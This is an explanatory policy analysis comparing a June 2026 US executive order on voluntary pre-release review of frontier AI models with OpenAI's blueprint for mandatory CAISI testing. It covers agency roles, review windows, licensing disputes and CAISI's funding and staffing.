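# OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal AI oversight and its differences with the White House

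## The paper, the executive order and the agencies involved

In the first week of June 2026, the White House and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each released a plan for how the United States government should examine the most powerful AI models before the public can use them. The White House's plan is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 2 (the June order). It sets up a voluntary review of models with strong hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models those are. OpenAI's plan is a policy paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A blueprint for a federal framework* (2026). In the blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to require that a civilian office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test the most capable models, without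 giving that office the power to block a release.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It takes effect without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. The blueprint, by contrast, has no force unless lawmakers act on it. The June order is also limited, because any actual regulation of AI would have to come from Congress, as Bond and Shivaram (2026) note in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*.

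### Frontier models, CAISI and the NSA

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise contracts and answer chemistry questions. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead in building such models and are sometimes called "frontier labs" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). The June order uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the NSA's director applies. A model that was very good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

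Both plans center on pre-release evaluation, which tests a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before the public gets access. Testers might check whether the model can break into a computer network, and whether it still refuses to do so when a user tries to trick it. An approval requirement (also called licensing or preclearance) goes further by barring a company from releasing a model until the government consents. OpenAI proposes making the test compulsory but leaving the release decision to the company.

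CAISI already does this kind of testing. It is a small part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, and it works through agreements with companies. Its newest agreements, announced on May 5, 2026, are with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the May announcement, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what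 the models can do when unrestricted.

The NSA, the country's signals intelligence agency, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It belongs to the defense department, which the administration calls the Department of War, so the June order assigns the NSA its tasks through the Secretary of War. Its staff know a great deal about attacking and defending computers and do most of their work in secret.

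### Why Washington turned to testing in spring 2026

On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's AI order, which had asked developers to run safety evaluations and to report on models with possible military uses (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*). In December 2025 he signed an order aimed at reducing the cost of complying with differing state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations to Congress for national AI legislation (the March framework). The White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists both among the president's achievements.

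On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of high-severity flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, gives examples that programmers have since fixed. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering, and it also worked out ways to exploit many of them.

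Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. This was worrying for a government because every frontier lab was trying to improve the same skills. Anthropic did not release Mythos publicly, but gave access to roughly 50 organisations that could use it to find and fix their own weaknesses. Those partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws by June 2, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners. Withholding one model could only delay the spread of these abilities, though. By early May, Axios reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities.

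Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risk, according to O'Brien. Within weeks the White House was drafting an order. Trump was due to sign it in the Oval Office on May 21, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the cancellation to a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement in practice and slow American companies in competition with China. Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed.

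Trump signed the final version twelve days later without a ceremony. The earlier text had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and Bond and Shivaram report that the White House cut this to 30. The opponents therefore won a shorter review, but the clause they most wanted, which rules out a licensing requirement, had already been in the leaked May draft in the same words.

### Which came first

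News of the signing was out by early afternoon on Tuesday, June 2; the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) is time-stamped 1:28 p.m. The blueprint also has June 2 on its cover, but June 3 is the better date for its publication. OpenAI's web page for the paper, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), gives June 3, as does a Bloomberg story available as Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) gives Tuesday as the release date.

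The paper also calls the White House's executive order "recent", so OpenAI knew the order was out when it finished the text. It probably knew much of the order's content earlier. Quartz (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other staff spent several weeks in talks with officials as the policy took shape. The blueprint's differences from the June order are therefore unlikely to be accidental.

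Altman was in Washington on June 3, on a trip arranged before the signing. He met administration officials at the White House and then the House leaders of both parties, Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Democrat Hakeem Jeffries, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Shape AI Collaborations in Washington Meetings*. OpenAI opposes a mandatory licence, but the paper it released that day calls for mandatory testing. Some coverage of the visit blurred that distinction. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* presented the visit as, in effect, an argument for keeping the testing voluntary.

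On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal AI law, the Great American AI Act (the draft House bill). Lawmakers circulate a discussion draft for comment before they formally introduce a bill (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The executive order, OpenAI's proposal and the draft House bill all came out within three days.

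### The blueprint's three parts

The first part is a national framework built from state laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 put safety duties on developers of frontier models, and OpenAI sees them as a consensus that Congress can adopt. It calls this route "reverse federalism" because states develop similar laws first and Congress then makes them national. Once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, OpenAI wants it to preempt, or displace, state laws on the same frontier risks. States would remain free to legislate in other areas, such as the protection of young users and the electricity supply.

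The second and longest part concerns CAISI. OpenAI wants Congress to make the office permanent in law, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to classified computers. Mandatory evaluation of the most capable models would begin only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, and the blueprint sets no date for this. OpenAI also wants outside organisations certified by CAISI to carry out periodic assessments, which would cover companies' internal use of models as well as new releases. The priority would be recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up AI development. OpenAI reports early signs of it in current systems and thinks it may become the defining governance problem of the next decade. A test just before release would come late for this purpose, since a company can use a model to build its successor long before releasing it.

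The third part is a resilience plan that involves the whole government, because OpenAI reasons that no testing regime will catch everything. OpenAI recommends coordination with other democracies, tighter export controls on advanced chips, and investment in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. The plan would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. This ban would put commercial pressure on developers that want government customers, even without a general testing law.

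### The June order's main sections

Most of the June order is about the government's own computers. Section 2 gives agencies 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of military and civilian systems, and to widen access to defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury must form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in which agencies and willing companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Officials must also look for existing grant money that could fund AI tools for finding flaws, and hire more security specialists.

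Section 3, which contains the model review, is the part that overlaps with the blueprint. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability and a voluntary framework for developers. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) puts that deadline at August 1. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counts as a covered frontier model. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and help to choose those partners. NIST has a consulting role, and the text does not name CAISI. The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence.

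Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The general provisions in section 5 make the order subject to the money Congress has already granted and give companies and citizens no new rights enforceable in court.

### A partial split

OpenAI's blueprint calls the June order "an important step forward". On the day of the signing, Altman wrote on X that the order "gets the balance right", a post that Quartz quotes and the Miami Herald dates to Tuesday. The next day he told a reporter that policymakers could reconcile the order with OpenAI's proposal, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Some of this is surely tact. OpenAI had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the White House, since it had taken part in the talks behind the order and agencies still had 60 days to fill in the details. But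 both sides do want the government to see powerful models early, and both reject an approval requirement.

They give different answers to five choices that a lawmaker faces:

- OpenAI would eventually make a pre-release evaluation compulsory for the most capable models, while under the June order a developer can simply decline to take part.
- OpenAI wants CAISI to lead the testing, and Trump gave the NSA's director the decision about which models count, on the basis of a classified benchmark.
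- Neither plan lets the government stop a release because of a bad result, but OpenAI would make developers publish the findings and how they responded, a duty that the June order lacks.
- Beyond the test itself, OpenAI proposes continuing duties such as audits and incident reports, covering risks from biological weapons to loss of control over AI, whereas the June order's review is limited to cyber capabilities.
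- On state law, OpenAI ties preemption to a full federal safety framework; the June order contains nothing on the subject, and the White House's position has to come from its December 2025 order and the March framework.

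## Choosing between required and voluntary testing

OpenAI's test would be compulsory, while the June order's review is voluntary. How much this difference matters depends on the details of both procedures, and the press reported some of them incorrectly.

### The voluntary procedure

Section 3(b) of the June order does not create a review by itself. In it, the White House tells the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design a framework together with AI developers. It lists three things that a developer "would be able to" do:

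1. The developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. The model may still be under development, so this can happen long before release.
2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure must protect the developer during that time.
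3. The developer can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can help secure critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The drafters were probably thinking of something like Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Press accounts often fail to distinguish the two dates. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, for instance, described the May version of this clause as access before a model's "wider release".

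The order doesn't say how long the partner stage must last, so a public launch could follow a day or half a year later. It also doesn't cover developers that skip the partners and launch straight to the public. The officials who design the framework would have to decide what the 30 days count back from in that case. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered the government five days would still be within the terms.

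### The required procedure

OpenAI's blueprint proposes that Congress require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, but only once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how risky the product is with those safeguards in place. It could also recommend fixes.

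A statute would set how long CAISI has to test a model, but OpenAI does not suggest a number of days. If CAISI runs out of time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could deploy the model without penalty.

OpenAI also tries to keep the test from delaying routine work. Developers update their models often, so the law would set thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, and minor updates could be released without one. Developers could also share the model with independent researchers and other outside testers before or during CAISI's review.

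OpenAI wants "enforceable consequences" for companies that break their safety obligations, but its blueprint doesn't specify a fine or other penalty for a developer that refuses the evaluation. A bill would have to add one to make the test mandatory in practice.

### What section 3(c) rules out

Under section 3(c) of the White House's June order, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Before the May draft, some administration officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reads section 3(c) as explicitly forbidding that approach.

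That reading is too strong, because the clause does not forbid licensing. It only stops officials from citing section 3 as their legal basis for a licence, and a later order or a new law could still provide one. An executive order cannot limit what Congress enacts, and section 5 of the June order preserves any authority the law gives an agency, so CAISI could still require tests if Congress told it to.

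The wording also does not clearly rule out OpenAI's proposal, a compulsory test that leaves the release decision with the developer. Licensing, preclearance and permitting all involve asking the government for permission, which the test would not require. However, "preclearance" is vague enough that an opponent could argue it covers the test.

The review is voluntary because section 3(b) imposes no duty and no penalty. The disclaimer in section 3(c) is mostly political. According to Lawfare, a site for legal and security analysis, the drafters expected critics to call the review a back-door licensing scheme and wrote the disclaimer to answer them.

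A disclaimer cannot do much about informal pressure to participate, however. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become "de facto standards of care", the level of caution expected of a responsible company. A developer that stayed out could face quiet pressure from officials or damage to its reputation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, went further and called the voluntarism a "continuing fiction", Lennett reports. Senator Bernie Sanders instead complained that the order is voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans.

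Both may be right, but about different companies. A developer that wants federal contracts has much more to lose by refusing than one that neither sells to the government nor wants to please it, and the June order gives officials no way to make the second kind take part. Voluntary review will therefore tend to reach the developers that were already willing to cooperate.

### Whether the May draft was mandatory

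Reports conflict on whether the draft that Trump declined to sign on May 21 would have compelled companies to take part in testing. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) described voluntary testing on May 20, as did CyberScoop on May 21. But SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote on May 22 that the draft called on developers to submit certain models "at least 90 days before their release".

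The leaked draft, which Gizmodo printed in full, set up a "voluntary framework" with access for "up to 90 days" before release to other trusted partners. Its section 3(c) matches the signed version. SiliconANGLE misreported the limit as "at least" 90 days.

The lobbying firm BGR found only two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. The signed order cut the draft's 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had pushed for 14. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult, above the director of NIST. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result a "minor win" for the industry and thought the fear of a voluntary system becoming mandatory remained.

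Companies fought over the length of a review window they were free to decline, probably because they did not expect to be able to decline it in practice. If a developer had four covered releases a year and always offered the full period, the government would have had one of its models under review for 360 days of the year with a 90-day window, and for 120 days with a 30-day window. PPC Land (2026) also reports a worry that the longer window could keep companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. The blueprint addresses this by allowing outside testing alongside CAISI's.

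### One model through both procedures

In this hypothetical example, a developer finishes a model on day 0, and both procedures cover it. Under the June order, the developer takes part fully and gives trusted partners 30 days with the model before the public launch. Under the blueprint, the example assumes that Congress has passed the law, CAISI is ready, and the statutory limit is 30 days.

| Day | June order | Blueprint |
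|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | The developer asks whether the model counts, and the NSA's director decides that it does. | The developer sees that the model meets the legal threshold. |
| 0 | The developer chooses to give the government access. | The developer must submit the model to CAISI, and may share it with outside testers as well. |
| 1 to 29 | Officials examine the model, and both sides agree on trusted partners. | CAISI tests the model's capabilities and safeguards. |
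| 30 | The partners receive the model and start looking for flaws in their own software. | CAISI's time runs out. It has either delivered its findings or missed the limit. |
| 31 | The partners continue their work. | The developer may launch publicly in either case. |
| 60 | The developer launches publicly. | The developer may have been on the market for a month. |

On these assumptions, the blueprint's compulsory procedure is quicker than the June order's voluntary one, so a developer that would have cooperated anyway loses no time and could gain some. A developer that would have refused could launch on day 0 under the June order but would have to wait up to 30 days under the blueprint. A longer statutory limit would change the comparison, so the number of days Congress chose would matter a great deal to companies.

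### The White House's case against compulsion

The White House's argument is mainly about speed. In the first section of the June order, it credits America's lead in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to Fortune (2026), Trump gave the same reason for cancelling the May signing, telling reporters "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and saying he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Sacks reportedly added that AI companies were already cooperating with the government, so a formal review would cause delay for little benefit.

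The point about cooperation has some support, since five leading developers had testing agreements with CAISI by May. But they signed when cooperation required little sacrifice, so the agreements are weak evidence of what one of them would do if a test might take weeks and a rival was about to launch. A legal requirement is meant for that situation. It would also apply to every developer, so none could gain a head start by skipping the test.

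The argument about China depends on how long testing delays a release. A month's delay for each major release matters in a fast-moving field, but it is a modest setback if the testers find a serious flaw in time to fix it. An open-ended review would be much harder to defend.

Required testing also has a drawback that the White House did not stress. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A close reading of OpenAI's June 2026 federal framework*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that a required evaluation works as a "tollbooth" for a startup just reaching the frontier. OpenAI promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for startups, but Khan replies that this depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for compliance, and the blueprint settles neither.

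Trump's supporters are divided over AI oversight. Gizmodo reports that Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders urged the president to sign the May order and called for more government oversight of powerful models.

In November 2026, Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, but objected to rules that would leave America in "a deep second position" behind China. He also claimed that China has no comparable limits, though Chinese rules in force since 2023 require security assessments for public chatbots and similar services that can influence public opinion.

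Ten days later, on November 19, Trump sounded more hostile in a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Business Standard, quotes him as saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". SI is short for "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published by Hürriyet Daily News, has "globalist" instead of "robust" in the quote.

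The disputed word affects whether Trump's statement would rule out an American testing law. Opposing "globalist" regulation would mean opposing international control of AI, which he had rejected before, and could still leave room for such a law. Opposing "robust" regulation would cover domestic rules too. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) also gives "robust", citing White House press pool reports, in which one group of journalists takes notes for the rest. Two outlets therefore give "robust" and one gives "globalist", but the two count as a single source if Bloomberg also used the pool's notes. The rest of Trump's sentence is broad with either word.

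Prokerala adds that, in the pool's excerpts, Trump did not name any bill or rule he wanted to stop. His remarks therefore don't show whether he would veto a law that required testing but not a licence. He has made clear that he would judge any such law by whether it slowed American companies down.

### The missed-deadline rule

OpenAI wants the evaluation to leave room for iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of improving versions and learning from how people use each one. The rule on missed deadlines protects that practice. Without it, CAISI could delay a model indefinitely by being slow, even though it has no power to block a release. OpenAI also objects to a "single institutional gatekeeper".

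To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose five developers each release four models a year that need testing, and CAISI has one team that takes 30 days per evaluation. Working without a break, the team would complete about 12 of the 20 evaluations in a year. The other 8 models would ship untested, and their developers would not have broken the rule.

Twelve is the best case because it assumes that the team always has a model waiting. If releases are evenly spaced, a new model arrives about every 18 days, so the second arrives while the team is still testing the first. When the team finishes, only about 18 days remain of the second model's 30-day limit, which is too few for a 30-day test. This happens with every other model, so the team evaluates 10 models and the other 10 ship untested.

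A second team would solve the problem as long as releases stayed evenly spaced, but competitors often launch close together. If all five developers submitted a model in the same week, the two teams would finish two evaluations within the limit, and the other three models would ship untested.

The figures illustrate Khan's main objection, that the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Khan expects models to come from about five frontier labs and estimates that the draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. At that level of funding, Khan sees hiring as a harder problem than computing power. Experts are scarce and AI companies can pay them more, whereas testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

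The blueprint partly answers this by starting the mandate only once CAISI has enough capacity, so an office that could test only 12 of 20 models should not be running a compulsory programme yet. But OpenAI does not specify who decides when CAISI is ready, or what happens if it later loses staff or money. If capacity drops after the mandate begins, models pass by default, so a future Congress that disliked the testing law could cut CAISI's budget instead of repealing the law.

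Khan proposes either funding that keeps pace with the number of evaluations or a different default, such as a time-limited extension when CAISI misses its deadline. Judging by the invented figures, an extension would help with a temporary rush, but a permanent shortage would require more staff. If each model gets one 30-day extension, two teams facing five simultaneous submissions finish four evaluations instead of two. A single team facing 20 evenly spaced models a year finishes 12 evaluations instead of 10, and the other 8 models still ship untested.

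An extension would also delay developers, and OpenAI could fairly object that a regulator might come to treat the longer limit as normal. Khan accepts that there is legitimate value in not placing "a single government censor" between a company and its release. A single extension with a fixed end date would respect that value, since the developer would still know how long its launch could be delayed.

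Lawmakers who adopted the rule would also have to decide when the time limit starts and what happens to an unfinished test. "Other constraints" is broad enough to cover delays that the developer caused, for instance by handing over the model late or with parts missing, so the limit should start only on the day CAISI has everything it needs. The blueprint does not require CAISI to finish a test after the model launches. Congress could add that requirement without delaying the release, and the public would at least learn afterwards what the testers found.

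## Choosing which agency tests and who sets the threshold

The choice of testing agency affects how often a deadline would pass with a test unfinished. OpenAI wants CAISI to take the lead. The White House gave the central decision to the director of the NSA, which has far more people and money than CAISI.

### Who does what under the June order

Under Section 3 of the June order, three departments jointly write the classified benchmark and design the voluntary framework: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security (through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). They must consult the president's science adviser, the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy from the White House) and the Secretary of Commerce (through the head of NIST). NIST, which is CAISI's parent institute, can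 therefore comment on the design but does not help decide it.

The White House's clause on the threshold assigns that determination to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other Department of War officials. It gives Commerce no role. The wording leaves it a little unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The difference is small in practice, because whoever sets a secret threshold also decides what it means.

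The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own score.

The order does not name the office that runs the tests. A developer gives access to "the Federal Government", so CAISI's staff could run them while the NSA controls the threshold. By October, CAISI had a role in the administration's testing framework, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

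Shared leadership was also causing friction in mid-June, with about six weeks left to finish the framework. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

### Who does what under the blueprint

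OpenAI wants CAISI to be the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety". The risks it has in mind extend beyond hacking to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and recursive self-improvement.

The blueprint asks policymakers to direct "national security agencies" to support CAISI's evaluations and "immediately make available personnel and data". It doesn't name the NSA, which would presumably be one of those agencies. Under the blueprint, CAISI, an office within Commerce, would run the process with the NSA's help, whereas under the June order the NSA decides and Commerce advises.

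OpenAI favored CAISI before the dispute began. In March 2025, it proposed to the White House that a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, could host voluntary model testing, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). By June 2026, OpenAI wanted the testing to become mandatory.

### Lehane's two objections

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, openly criticized the NSA's role when he spoke to reporters on the morning of June 3. Politico reported his remarks in a story that Simple News Channel reposted. Lehane called the June order a "validation" of his company's work on a regulatory framework, then gave two reasons for a larger CAISI role.

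His first argument was that CAISI can already do sophisticated testing and has working relationships with OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies. Politico added that the NSA had no such relationships. This is a good argument for starting with CAISI, but it is weaker in the long run because CAISI's relationships rest on voluntary agreements, and the NSA could negotiate its own. That would take time, though, and the White House had given its agencies only 60 days.

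Lehane's second objection was to the classified benchmark. "When do you hit the capability threshold?" he asked, and suggested that the government establish some criteria. The June order does let a developer ask whether a model counts, but the developer can learn little about its next model from the answer. Suppose the NSA tells a developer that its spring model is below the threshold and its autumn model is above it. The developer cannot tell whether the autumn model is better at finding flaws, better at exploiting them, or unchanged while the NSA moved the threshold. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* advised developers to monitor the benchmarking process, but this is hard to do because the process is classified.

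There are decent reasons for some secrecy. A published hacking benchmark would show foreign governments what American officials consider dangerous, and developers could train a model to score just under the threshold. But these reasons apply mainly to the test's tasks. The NSA could keep the tasks secret and still publish the kinds of ability it measures and the rough threshold, which is all Lehane asked for.

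The administration announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework but did not disclose the contents or when companies would begin using it, Fortune (2026) reported the next day. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits. A White House official said the administration was engaging with "many more", but the uncertainty Lehane complained about was probably greatest for developers that had not seen the draft.

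### Ball's argument about licensing

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, called OpenAI's plan reasonable in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Ball argued that testing remains distinct from licensing if a civilian agency does it in mostly unclassified ways, but that classifying the process raises the risk that it "morphs into a de facto mandatory permitting/licensing system".

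The post doesn't explain how that would happen, but the steps are easy to infer. Officials would tell a developer that a model worries them. If the test were public, outside experts could check the result, and the developer could launch anyway and defend its decision. With a secret test, the developer would have no way to show customers or investors that the officials are wrong, and the June order gives it no right it could enforce in court. The safe course would be to wait until the officials are satisfied, which amounts to asking for permission even though nobody has written a licensing rule.

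Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complicated this argument later in June by imposing export controls on Anthropic. The controls led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models and, in Axios's judgement, effectively created a licensing regime. Commerce is a civilian department, and it houses CAISI. Mowshowitz agrees with OpenAI that power should not concentrate in the NSA, but he expects the White House and the security agencies to act on a sufficiently alarming test result whether or not a law authorises them to. That would apply to results from CAISI as much as those from the NSA. Moving the tests to a civilian office would therefore not prevent informal licensing, though open methods and published results would make it easier to see and contest.

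Ball wrote the post shortly before joining OpenAI. He announced the move on June 18, in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), and his start date was July 6, according to *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), a notice from FAI, the think tank where he worked. In a June 26 essay quoted by SmarterX, he described as fact what he had earlier warned of as a risk, writing that the order "was really establishing a de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". The timing is a reason to be careful with his praise for the blueprint, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

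### The case for the NSA

OpenAI's own paper contains some of the best support for the other side. The blueprint lists assets that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, cybersecurity expertise and secure computing environments. The NSA has a great deal of all three for hacking. To judge whether a model is dangerous, a tester has to compare it with what skilled attackers can already do and with the weak points of real targets, and much of that knowledge is secret.

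Under the blueprint, the NSA would have to share this knowledge with an office in the Commerce Department. Khan warns that the necessary clearances, data-sharing arrangements and interagency procedures do not exist in usable form, and that setting them up may be harder than gathering the intelligence. Having the NSA lead the testing of cyber capabilities avoids most of that work.

Lehane (2026) later made a similar argument in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on July 15. He wrote that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts who have "access to classified systems". By that standard, the NSA would be a better choice than CAISI, at least for cyber. He still wanted a stronger CAISI, but now wrote that any federal law should "carefully consider" its part in the testing and its relationship with other agencies, which is softer than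 the June wording. OpenAI may have changed its mind a little, or it may have been polite to an administration that was still drafting the framework.

The NSA's advantage is limited to cyber, though. It has no comparable claim to expertise in biology or in assessing whether a model would evade human control. It also uses software flaws for espionage, so unlike CAISI, it has a reason to keep secret some of the flaws a model finds.

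Lawmakers could have the NSA run the classified part of the cyber tests and have CAISI publish the criteria, cover the other risks and deliver the overall findings. The blueprint allows this split, since it calls for the security agencies to support evaluations in their own fields. The June order allows part of it, because it does not specify who runs the tests. The main conflict between the two plans is over who sets the threshold. The White House gave that job to the NSA's director, while OpenAI wants Congress to write the threshold into law or assign it to a civilian body.

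### What CAISI needs and what it has

The Commerce Department created the office as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither its creation nor the renamings gave the office a basis in law.

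OpenAI's blueprint lists what CAISI would need before it could run a mandatory programme. Most figures for comparison come from the Transformer article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November.

| What OpenAI asks for | CAISI's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Permanent status and clear powers in law | No statute sets out its duties, and neither agencies nor companies have to act on its findings. |
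| Sufficient funding | Congress provides $10 million a year. A $10 million loan, split over two years, brings 2026 to about $15 million. |
| Fast hiring at competitive pay | It has less than a third of the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, and in November it had no permanent director. |
| Access to classified computing | Khan describes this as a substantial procurement and security project in its own right. |
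| A director who reports to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet-level official | The office sits inside NIST, whose head is also its acting director. |

ABC News gives CAISI one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, while Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's. The ratios differ because of the loan, which raises CAISI's budget from $10 million to $15 million. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so both articles imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

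Two bills would raise CAISI's funding. The draft House bill would authorise $100 million, putting CAISI slightly ahead of Britain, but Transformer gave it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, expects that the office could then do roughly what it does now, slightly better. The $20 million would not pay for a compulsory testing programme that had to keep up with every major release.

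Besides money, CAISI lacks stable leadership. In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The power to hire quickly is of little use if the White House can dismiss a recruit within a week. CAISI has kept some very strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI.

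CAISI's agreements with companies, which are central to Lehane's case, are less secure than he made them sound. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the web page describing the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. There is also little public evidence of what CAISI's testing has achieved. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. That comparison may be unfair, since CAISI could have shared its findings privately with officials or companies.

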